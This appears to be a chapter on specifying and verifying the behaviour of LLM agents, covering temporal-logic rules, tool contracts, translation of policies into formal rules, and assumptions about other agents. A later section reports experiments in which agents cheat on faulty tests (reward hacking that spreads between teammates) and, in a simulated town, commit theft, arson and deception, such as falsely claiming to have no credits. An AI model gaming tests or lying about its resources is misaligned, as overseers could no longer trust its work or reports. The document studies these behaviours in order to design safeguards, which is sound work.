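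On their benchmark of 656 cases, Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one correct action, it succeeded in 60.3% of tasks.

### Always, eventually and before

Engineers often write trace rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. "Always" means that a statement is true at every step from now on, and "eventually" means that it is true at some step. A rule about single actions becomes a rule about the whole trace once "always" stands in front of it:

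always (refund → amount ≤ $100)

The arrow means "if ... then". An example with "eventually" comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, which presents a system that checks an LLM agent's plans and blocks tool calls that break the rules. One of their rules requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards:

always (write → eventually read)

Like "the agent eventually buys the monitors", this is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the designer adds a deadline, such as the end of the task.

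To express "before", engineers use "until". The rule that a look-up comes before any cancellation is

(not cancel) until look-up

The standard "until" also requires the look-up to happen at some point, so an agent that receives no requests all day breaks the rule by doing nothing. The designer therefore wants "weak until", a variant that drops this requirement.

Even with weak until, the formula is too loose. Once the agent has looked up any reservation at all, it may cancel every other one. He and colleagues avoid this by using first-order logic, which can refer to particular calls and their contents. Their rule is

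∀c₁: Cancel(x). ∃c₂: Look-up(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ and x = x′

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that looked up the same reservation. Other rules also constrain the results of calls. For instance, before cancelling, the agent must have confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights. Another rule requires the refund amount to derive from data the agent retrieved about that reservation, so the agent cannot make it up.

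The look-up rule still does not limit how old the look-up may be. If the customer or another agent can change the reservation in the meantime, the designer should add a time limit or require a fresh look-up.

### Contracts for tools

Rules about an agent's tool calls are only useful if the tools do what the designer thinks they do. A tool contract records this as a precondition, which must be true of the inputs before the agent calls the tool, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees in return. In He and colleagues' example of a payment tool, the precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

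The precondition and postcondition place responsibility on different parties. If the agent calls the tool with a negative amount, the agent is at fault. If the tool takes a valid payment and returns no confirmation, the tool or its description is at fault, and any proof that relied on the description no longer applies. For the firm buying monitors, the order tool's precondition could be that the full price, including every charge, is at most $180 a unit. Its postcondition could be that the seller bills exactly that price. The firm can enforce the precondition itself, but the postcondition is an environment assumption about the seller unless the payment system blocks any higher charge.

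### Working through the refund rules

Suppose the firm gives its customer-service agent two limits: at most $100 per refund, and at most $300 per customer per day. Let aᵢ be the amount of refund number *i*. The rules are

aᵢ ≤ 100 for every *i*, and

Σ aⱼ ≤ 300 for every *i*,

where the sum covers refund *i* and all earlier refunds to the same customer on the same day. One customer then asks for five refunds of $90.

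| Refund | Amount | Customer's total for the day | $100 limit | $300 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $90 | kept | kept |
| 2 | $90 | $180 | kept | kept |
| 3 | $90 | $270 | kept | kept |
| 4 | $90 | $360 | kept | broken |
| 5 | $90 | $450 | kept | broken |

Every refund is within the per-refund limit, but the fourth exceeds the daily limit. A program that checks each refund separately would approve all five. But if the system keeps a running total for each customer, the program can enforce the daily limit using only the current state and the next action, rather than the whole trace.

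The rules leave several questions open. If "day" means a calendar day, the agent can pay three refunds just before midnight and three just after, for a total of $540 within minutes. Applying the limit to a rolling 24-hour period prevents this. A customer with two accounts may count as two customers. If a refund request times out and the agent tries again, the designer has to decide whether to count one refund or two.

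The per-refund limit has a larger flaw. An agent that may not refund a $150 purchase in one payment can refund it in two payments of $75 without breaking either rule. If the firm wanted a person to review every large refund, it should have applied the limit to the total refunded for each purchase.

### Forbidding outcomes or contributions

The daily limit can also be read as a rule about outcomes or as a rule about the agent's own contribution. Under the outcome rule, no customer may receive more than $300 in refunds in a day. Under the contribution rule, the agent may not issue a refund that leaves a customer's total for the day above $300. If a human clerk has already paid a customer $350 that day, the outcome rule is broken whatever the agent does, but the agent can still follow the contribution rule by paying nothing more.

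It is easier to prove that an agent keeps a contribution rule, because the proof needs no model of the other agents. In an open environment, the hard limits on an agent should therefore concern its own actions. (The traffic rules proposed for automated vehicles face the same choice.)

Yet several agents' actions can add up to an outcome that nobody permitted. Suppose the firm runs two refund agents, and both see that a customer has received $180 today. Each pays $90, expecting a total of $270, and the customer ends up with $360. The firm can prevent this by having a shared ledger check each refund against the daily limit and record it in a single step. Or it can give each agent a daily allowance of $150 per customer, so that together they never exceed the $300 limit. The allowance requires no communication between the agents, but it can block refunds that the limit would permit. If each refund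 is $90, each agent can pay only one, for a total of two, although the limit has room for three.

An agent can also cause an outcome through someone else. For example, it could persuade a colleague's agent to pay the fourth refund without issuing a refund itself. A careful contribution rule therefore covers requests and instructions as well as payments.

Contribution rules also let an agent stand by while others do harm. Weld and Etzioni considered "vigilant" agents that would prevent violations by a named person or by everyone. They pointed out that such an agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it may tidy away something they still need. They also thought users would probably find it extremely annoying, and that it might neglect its own work to keep looking for dangers to prevent. A duty to report a violation to a person would avoid most of these problems, though it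 helps only if the person can act in time.

### Translation from ordinary language

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and few of their staff can write temporal logic. LLMs can translate the policies, but it is unclear how well they do it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck for the whole field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark preserved the meaning of the original text.

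Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), and each describes a single model. The models translated descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for starting states, goals and possible actions. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without training for the task, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after such training. The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and none of them was a safety rule. Many of the errors occurred because the models tended to assign types to objects in domains that did not use types.

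The range that Dantas and colleagues quote reflects what models could do in 2024, and newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested about 60 of its problems. On the first attempt and without a worked example, GPT-5.5 got 93% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 97%. The sample was small and its problems were shorter than most in the original dataset, but they were not easy, since the older GPT-4.1-mini got only 18% right.

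Translation also works fairly well when the people writing the goals are not experts. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the vocabulary provided, and the correct response was to point this out. In total, the six models produced a formula for such a goal 18 times and wrongly rejected an expressible goal 9 times. For safety rules, inventing a formula is the worse mistake. A rule such as "treat customers fairly" may correspond to nothing in the agent's records, and a firm that relied on an invented formula would be checking something it did not ask for.

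Temporal rules are harder to write down. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on a single try, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, was right 63% of the time. The most common errors in the 450 formulas were missing parts of the requirement (32 cases) and badly formulated basic statements (29 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

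One requirement permitted a manual override except under two special conditions. The models got it right in only 17% of attempts. A typical answer amounted to

always (neither condition → override permitted)

When one of the conditions applies, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole statement true whether or not the system permits an override. The formula therefore never forbids anything under the conditions that the requirement was about. The missing part is

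always (either condition → override not permitted)

The requirement was short. So was another that the models usually got wrong, which said that only the person who started a call may talk. Models often left out either the speaker or the listeners. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) likewise reports that success falls as formulas grow larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the original text predicts success less consistently. A reviewer should therefore not approve a rule just because it is short.

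### Omitted rules, conflicting rules and proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect translation of a policy into formulas will lack any rule the policy omits. The refund policy above does not mention store credit, so an agent that grants a customer $5,000 of it complies. To look for missing formulas, He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause and checked that every enforceable rule about changes to records had at least one. They ended up with 24 to 41 formulas for each of three benchmarks, after a few hours' work on each. When they audited their results, they still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones. Their check also covers only the record of tool calls, so it may not catch an agent that misleads a customer in conversation.

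Rules can also conflict. An agent can always obey prohibitions on its own actions by refusing to act, but a prohibition can conflict with a duty. Suppose the firm also promises to refund faulty goods on the day of return, and a customer brings back $450 worth. The agent cannot keep both the promise and the daily limit. Dantas and colleagues raise the same problem for the written principles that some developers use to train models, since two principles may conflict and ordinary language provides no formal way to detect it. An explicit order of priority, like the one Weld and Etzioni gave their conditions, determines in advance which rule to follow. The firm might put the limit first and have the agent refer the remaining $150 in refunds to a person.

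A proof doesn't protect against any of these mistakes. As Dantas and colleagues point out, a verifier that works from a wrong formula may find no violation in an unsafe plan. The proof is valid, but it proves a different property from the one the designer intended. Suppose a designer sets a refund limit of 10,000, believing that the refund tool counts in cents and that the limit is therefore $100, but the tool counts in dollars. The verifier may then prove that no refund exceeds 10,000, and the agent may still pay out $10,000 at a time.

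Using the wrong names in a rule is equally dangerous. In tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that the main failure was writing well-formed formulas with terms that did not match the ones provided. If a rule begins "if refund_issued" but the system records the event as "refund_paid", the condition is never true and every trace passes.

Automated checks catch some of these errors but miss others. In the test by Rosa and colleagues, all 59 of GPT-5.5's final answers passed every automatic check, including a review by a language model, yet four did not match the meaning of the reference problem. In a separate manual audit of 24 answers, the verdict of their language-model reviewer matched the human verdict on only 13. The reviewer accepted three of the seven answers the humans judged unfaithful.

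### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who can't read temporal logic can still test a specification by running example traces through it. Some examples must pass and others must fail, and the policy's owner should decide which before seeing the formulas. For the refund and cancellation rules, a useful set might be:

| Example trace | Right verdict | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No actions at all | Pass | "Until" that demands a look-up |
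| One refund of $100 | Pass | "Less than" in place of "at most" |
| One refund of $101 | Fail | Wrong units or a wrong name |
| Four refunds of $90 to one customer in a day | Fail at the fourth | No running total |
| Four refunds of $90 to four customers | Pass | One total for all customers |
| Three refunds of $90 before midnight, three after | Fail, if the firm wants a rolling limit | Calendar day in place of 24 hours |
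| Look up reservation A, then cancel reservation B | Fail | No match between the reservations |
| Cancel reservation A, then look it up | Fail | No order between the calls |

Examples that must fail are especially important because a formula that is always true passes all the others. Each rule needs at least one trace that breaks it and no other rule. If the reviewer cannot construct such a trace, the rule is redundant or empty. If a rule has an exception, one example should fall inside that exception. Such an example would have exposed the faulty override formula at once.

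Newcomb and Ochoa advise reviewers to take special care with ambiguous requirements and with any formula containing "if ... then". They also suggest giving non-experts a plain-language explanation of each formula and a timeline showing when the formula is true. If the model that wrote the formula also explains it, the explanation may repeat the model's misreading of the policy. It is safer to have someone who has not seen the policy put the formula into words, and then compare their wording with the policy.

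Another useful check is to have two people or models formalise the same policy independently. A logic solver can then search for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and the policy's owner can decide which verdict is right without reading either formula. Comparing the formulas by eye is not enough, because two that look different may mean the same thing. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent in how it wrote its formulas, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

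None of these checks will find a harm that nobody has thought of. To look for such harms, the firm can ask someone to try to cause the loss it fears without breaking any written rule. Someone testing the refund policy may think of splitting payments, opening a second account or asking for store credit, and the firm can add a rule for each before a customer tries it.

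## Choosing what to assume about the other agents

A rule about the agent's own actions can hold whatever the sellers do. But the firm also cares about results that depend on the sellers, such as the final bill for the monitors. To guarantee anything about those, the designer has to choose a set B of behaviours that counterparties might show, and then establish that

for every behaviour *b* in B, every trace of the agent dealing with *b* satisfies the specification.

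A guarantee for a large B still holds for any smaller set inside it, but it usually requires a more cautious agent. Engineers of automated vehicles make the same choice when they assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front, which determines the safe following distance.

Suppose sellers can add a charge after the agent has accepted a quote, and the firm wants to pay at most $180 per monitor in total. The highest quote the agent may accept depends on what the designer assumes about the sellers.

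**They may do anything physically or technically possible.** A seller may then add any charge that the payment system lets through. If the agent pays with an ordinary company card, no quote is low enough. The designer can respond by changing what is possible. With a card that can pay out at most $36,000 for the 200 monitors, the agent can accept any quote up to $180. (A seller might still take the money and ship nothing, so the firm should also withhold payment until delivery.)

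**Other agents stay within stated limits.** If a marketplace caps extra charges at $10 per monitor, the agent can safely accept quotes up to $170, but only while somebody enforces the cap.

**They are rational.** A surprise charge of $12 on each of 200 monitors would earn a seller $2,400. If the firm's complaint would cost that seller $5,000 in future profits, a rational seller won't add the charge, so the agent can accept quotes up to $180. This reasoning doesn't protect the firm against a seller who is about to leave the market.

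The agent can assume that other agents will behave like those in past data. If the extra charge was at most $6 in nine out of ten past purchases, an agent with a $180 limit can accept quotes up to $174 and expect to stay within the limit about nine times in ten.

| Assumption | What the designer gains | Cost in caution | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything possible | A guarantee that covers sellers nobody has studied | Highest: the agent refuses many good deals unless the designer can restrict what is possible | An event the analysis ruled out, often noticed only through the loss |
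| Stated limits | A firm guarantee with a known margin | Moderate: the agent refuses a $172 quote from a seller who would have added nothing | A single breach, which the firm can usually trace to one seller |
| Rationality | Predictions about sellers with no track record | Low, if the designer knows what the sellers want | Conduct that seems to harm the seller, though a wrong guess about its aims looks the same |
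| Past data | A margin fitted to ordinary conduct | Low, but some misses are certain to occur | More misses than expected, visible only after several purchases |

The firm can make different assumptions for different properties. It can assume the worst case for the price limit, rely on the marketplace's rules for delivery dates, and use past data for its budget. The chance that any of these assumptions is false is part of the residual risk.

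### Why rationality does not secure prediction

In game theory, a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other players. To predict what a rational seller will do, an observer therefore needs to know both its payoffs and its beliefs.

Knowing that an agent is rational can rule out little about what it will do. In the game of matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. It is rational for A to show whichever side A expects B to show, so someone who knows only that A is rational cannot rule out either action.

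Players who meet repeatedly may learn to predict each other. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) model a game that repeats forever, in which each player knows its own payoffs. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy it thinks the others might use, where a strategy is a complete rule for how to act after any history, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players' predictions become accurate in the long run if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

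A standard bound explains why a grain is enough. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy an initial probability *w*, the expected sum of its squared errors in predicting the probability of heads, over all rounds, is at most

½ ln(1/w).

If *w* is one in a thousand, the bound is about 3.5. The player can therefore expect to be wrong by 50 percentage points or more in at most about 14 rounds, however long the game lasts.

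The economist John Nachbar objected that the condition may be very hard to satisfy. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate his objection with matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A starts from a uniform prior, sees six heads in ten rounds, and puts the chance of heads in the next round at 7/12, or 58%. A's best response is to show heads for certain. B, who reasons the same way, still thinks that A is tossing a biased coin. Over time, each player switches between certain heads and certain tails, behaviour that neither believed possible. Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the strategies those beliefs lead to. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence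 to Nash Equilibrium*, later gave the first necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of updating to lead to equilibrium.

Foster and Young went further and proved that in some games no learning rule works, whatever the players initially believe. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Two players endlessly repeat a game with finitely many actions that is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) apart from small random changes to the payoffs. In every equilibrium of the original game, each action has some probability of being played.
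- The random changes are independent, come from a continuous distribution, and happen once, before play begins. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's.
- Both players are perfectly rational, value later payoffs less than earlier ones to any degree, and learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

If the random changes are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if its forecast probabilities approach the actual ones, so it doesn't have to guess the result of a coin toss. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

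The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round, a case another economist, James Jordan, had already analysed. Suppose both players forecast well. If A is certain to show heads, B foresees this and shows tails. But A foresees B's choice and also shows tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same kind of contradiction rules out every other pair of certain actions, so at least one player, say B, must be choosing at random.

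A rational player chooses at random only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Say that B wins *b₁* dollars with tails against heads, wins *b₂* dollars with heads against tails, and loses one dollar if the coins match. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability *q*, B's two actions are equally good only when

q(b₁ + 1) = (1 − q)(b₂ + 1).

At *q* = 0.5, for instance, *b₁* and *b₂* would have to be exactly equal, but both were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B's forecast can take only finitely many values. The probability that the equation ever holds is therefore zero. The same applies to A, so neither player chooses at random, and at least one forecast must be wrong.

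Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might follow complicated patterns that involve no randomness. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, neither can expect to win much, since the other would then have to expect to lose. If one player's next action were nearly certain, the other could exploit it and win too much for this to hold. Both players must therefore choose at random for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence among the payoffs.

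The firm's agent may face a similar game when it decides whether to check invoices. If it always checks, sellers gain nothing by padding the bill. If no seller pads the bill, checking wastes effort, but once the agent stops checking, padding becomes profitable again. This game is not exactly zero-sum, but the argument about short-sighted players still applies because no pair of actions chosen with certainty is stable. The argument does not apply when a buyer and a seller both do best by dealing honestly, because each can then correctly expect honesty from the other.

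The theorem does not rule out weaker predictions, and Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour. Their proof uses the fact that a player can toss a fair coin in every round and expect to lose almost nothing on average, whatever the opponent does. So A can limit its expected losses without predicting B, which is the approach a designer takes under the worst-case assumption.

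### Chaos among simple learners

Perhaps the difficulty comes from the players' sophistication, and simple learners with known rules would be easier to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, tested this idea with rock–paper–scissors. Each of their two simulated players starts with a certain frequency for each move and gradually shifts towards moves that do better than its own average. If *xᵢ* is the frequency of move *i*, then

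rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of move i − average payoff of all moves).

A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores ε for the first player and −ε for the second. The equations are deterministic, and the simulation includes every detail of how both players learn.

When ε is zero, the frequencies follow regular paths. When ε is 0.25, some starting points lead to regular paths and others to chaos. In one set of runs, the first player started with 50% rock, a few per cent paper and the rest scissors. The path was chaotic with 3% paper and regular with 4%. Sato and colleagues describe the two types of path as so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

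In a chaotic run, tiny differences grow exponentially. With 1% paper at the start, the measured growth rate was about 0.049 per unit of time. If the gap between two runs kept growing at that rate, it would go from one part in a million to one part in ten after about 235 units. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 47 units. An observer who fully understands how the learners work therefore still can't predict their behaviour far ahead without knowing their current state extremely precisely.

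As in Foster and Young's game, averages are easier to predict than single rounds. Each player's long-run average payoff equals what it would earn in equilibrium, although its payoff fluctuates more. The result concerns one game and one idealised, continuous learning rule. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a follow-up study, found cycles and chaos when the learners also forget old experience. Sato and colleagues expect chaos to be even more common in complicated games, but they did not demonstrate it there.

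### Margins from past errors

A designer who cannot predict sellers by reasoning about them can use the errors in earlier predictions. Suppose the firm predicted in 99 past purchases that the bill would match the quote. Each error is the extra charge per monitor. The firm sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is $6. It then predicts that the next bill will exceed the quote by at most $6 per monitor. This general method is called conformal prediction, and the range of outcomes the prediction allows is called a prediction set.

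The prediction has a 90% chance of being right if the next purchase is exchangeable with the past ones, which means that every order in which the 100 cases might have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). It is no larger than the 90th past error exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, and the chance of that is 90/100. With *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error at position

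k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This calculation does not require a good prediction model or any theory of why sellers add charges. A bad model only makes the margin wider. But guarding against rare events requires a lot of data. With 99 past errors, the firm can reach 99% coverage only by setting the margin to the largest of them, and for 99.9% it needs at least 999.

The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 past cases. For any particular set, the true coverage typically lies within about three percentage points of 90%. Coverage may also differ between groups. If four-fifths of purchases are from established sellers and the margin covers 97.5% of those, it could cover only 60% of purchases from newcomers and overall coverage would still be 90%.

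Exchangeability is plausible when the other party does not react. Alcorn and Hammad (2025), in *Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty*, trained a neural network to predict another vehicle's moves on a simulated grid from its past movements. The predictions stayed within the study's risk limit up to seven steps ahead. The other vehicle followed a fixed policy, and the predicting vehicle could not influence it.

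Sellers react to the agent's cut-off. Once the firm's agent accepts quotes up to $174, a seller who would have honestly quoted $180 can quote $174 and add $12, for a total of $186. If 30% of sellers start doing this and the margin still covers 90% of the others, coverage drops to 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. Recalculating the margin from new purchases does not fix this, because each new margin changes the behaviour it is meant to predict. The margin, the 90th of 99 errors, is now about $12, so the agent lowers its cut-off to $168, and the same sellers quote $168 and add $18.

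The firm can watch for this by counting misses. If the true miss rate is 10%, six or more misses in 20 purchases happen by chance only about 1% of the time. A more systematic remedy is adaptive conformal inference, which changes the permitted miss rate after every case:

α(next) = α(now) + γ(0.1 − miss), where miss is 1 or 0.

A miss lowers α and so widens the next margin, while a success narrows it slightly. If α falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite, and the agent buys nothing until α recovers. Since no miss can occur during that time, α can never fall far below zero. Adding up all the steps gives

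total misses − 0.1 × T = (first α − last α)/γ

after *T* cases. If α starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the right-hand side is always below 3. In 1,000 cases there can be at most 102 misses, whatever the sellers do.

This guarantee holds without exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run count of misses. Sellers could still make the misses fall on the largest orders, and if they keep adapting, the agent may refuse to buy much of the time.

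Designers can also change the agent's policy in small steps, collect new errors after each step, and add a margin for the other agents' reaction. If a policy change alters the probability of any set of outcomes by at most *d*, coverage falls by at most *d*. In the example, 30% of sellers changed their conduct, so coverage could not fall below 60%. However, the designer has to know *d* in advance and cannot learn it from data collected before the change. The statistical guarantee therefore depends on having good grounds for a stated limit on how strongly sellers react.

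### When an agent's behaviour depends on its company

Past data can mislead even if the counterparty never reacts to the firm's agent, because an LLM agent's behaviour may depend on which other agents are around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. The first 14 experiments, with 16,129 of the agents, all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

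When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, which a program marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. But a third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

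Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first measurement, the share of cheats had reached 30% without warnings from honest agents and 12% with them.

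The effect varied with the model and the setting. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that follows the rule in one setting may not do so in another. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a different experiment, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

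The agents in these experiments were teammates, and their shared record contained working code for an otherwise impossible test. Competing sellers are less likely to see one another's methods in such detail, so the percentages are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a marketplace. The experiments do show that the same model can go from rarely breaking a rule to nearly always breaking it when the only change is what it sees other agents do. A failure rate measured on isolated agents is therefore a poor basis for assumptions about agents in a group.

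In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed agents from different companies together for much longer. They built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where agents could talk, vote, trade credits and use over 120 tools. They ran five versions of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents in each. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five had the same roles, starting conditions and rules, which forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The table shows the share of actions that were thefts, assaults or arson.

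| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude agents attracted the most attention because they committed no such offences among their own kind but some in the mixed town. One of the two Claude agents committed all three offences, out of 8,168 actions, which is weak evidence of a change for the worse. Grok's tenfold improvement is a much larger change, and it suggests that the presence of different agents can also restrain an agent.

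The Claude agents had not kept every rule in the Claude-only town either. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases there of agents claiming to have no credits left when they still had some, the highest number in any of the five towns. None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. Whether the Claude agents behaved worse in the mixed town therefore depends on the rule in question.

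Akkil and colleagues ran each version "several times" without giving the number, and their figures come from one representative run of each. They say the broad outcomes were consistent across runs but make no causal claims about the models. The paper reports 237 violations in the mixed town, but *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary of the study, reports 352 crimes.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It advertises "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks" in *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, and the trade publication Verdict quotes the company's co-founder Satya Nitta as concluding from the study that safeguards based on formal verification are needed. Such safeguards may well be useful, but the study compared models and populations and did not test any such safeguards. The agents could burn down buildings because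 the platform gave them a tool for arson, and removing that tool would have prevented the fires without formal verification.

Both experiments are relevant to the firm's own agent as well as the sellers' agents. An agent that behaved well in tests with honest sellers may behave differently after a week of dealing with dishonest ones, so the firm should include dishonest sellers in its tests.

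## Rules of conduct that let agents rely on one another

Drivers can pass thousands of strangers without predicting what each one will do because they keep to the right and rely on the others to do the same. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call this kind of rule a social law. It restricts what every agent may do, so each designer gives up some options but can rely on the other agents to follow the rule.

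The motivating example was a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different people. A single programmer could not reasonably control all of them, and would have to revise every program whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots instead negotiated each encounter or appealed to a central controller, the number of messages could become unmanageable. A keep-right law prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller.

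A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, so a law must leave the agents enough freedom to reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz have the designer list the states that an agent may need to reach, such as being at a certain workbench. A law is useful if an agent in any listed state has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other listed state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

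### Traffic laws on a grid

Their main example is a group of robots moving on an *n* × *n* grid. At each time step, a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. The robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times.

Under the simplest law, all the robots follow one loop through every square. They move constantly, at the same pace and in the same direction, so none can catch up with another. The robots don't need sensors. But on a 100 × 100 grid the loop has 10,000 squares, and a robot that has just passed its destination needs 9,999 steps to get back.

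A better law works for any number of robots below *n*. Each robot travels from a square next to the bottom right corner to the top left corner, then along the top row and down the right-hand column to where it began. On the way to the top left corner, it may take any shortest path that stays out of the top row until the end. All shortest paths from the starting square to a given square have the same length, so two robots that set out at different times never reach that square together. One circuit of the 100 × 100 grid takes 396 steps and can include any square the robot chooses. The robots still need no sensors and don't have to know which paths the others have picked.

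A third law gives the robots more freedom if they are few and can sense their immediate neighbours. It sets one-way streets, first-come-first-served junctions, a limit on turns and a fixed procedure for entering and leaving each block. Under this law, a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of *n* steps can take up to about three times as long. Over long distances, the robots use hardly any extra energy.

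### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Designing such a law is difficult because an action may work only if the law forbids some other action. Suppose a robot can safely go east through a corridor only if the law forbids going west through it. Each ban makes some trips possible and others impossible, and the designer has to find a combination of bans that leaves every necessary trip possible. With 40 such corridors, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to choose the directions.

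The designer has to solve this problem only once, before the agents start, and many practical cases are easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that the designer can find a useful law quickly if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Onn and Tennenholtz (*Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization*, 1997) give an algorithm that produces traffic laws for any network that stays connected after losing any one junction. When several useful laws exist, the designer can choose one that restricts the agents as little as possible. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (*Minimal Social Laws*, 1998) argue that such a law gives agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

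### Reasons to obey

All these guarantees depend on every agent obeying, and Shoham and Tennenholtz end by asking how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) added that if each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some agents to follow a law.

Keeping to the right is in each driver's own interest as long as the others do it. With many other rules, an agent can gain by breaking the rule while others follow it. If a marketplace required every quote to include all charges, the firm buying monitors would no longer have to predict which sellers add a handling fee. But a seller who secretly added $12 could quote a lower price than the honest sellers and win the order. A rule like this needs enforcement or the threat of lost future business. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in traffic,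 where a driver may let another car cross the lane only if it commits to moving on.

In an open environment, some agents will break the rules whatever the incentives, so the rules should also specify how an agent responds to a violation and what it can still rely on.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, covers both cases. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses the duty as common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, then states those rules mathematically.

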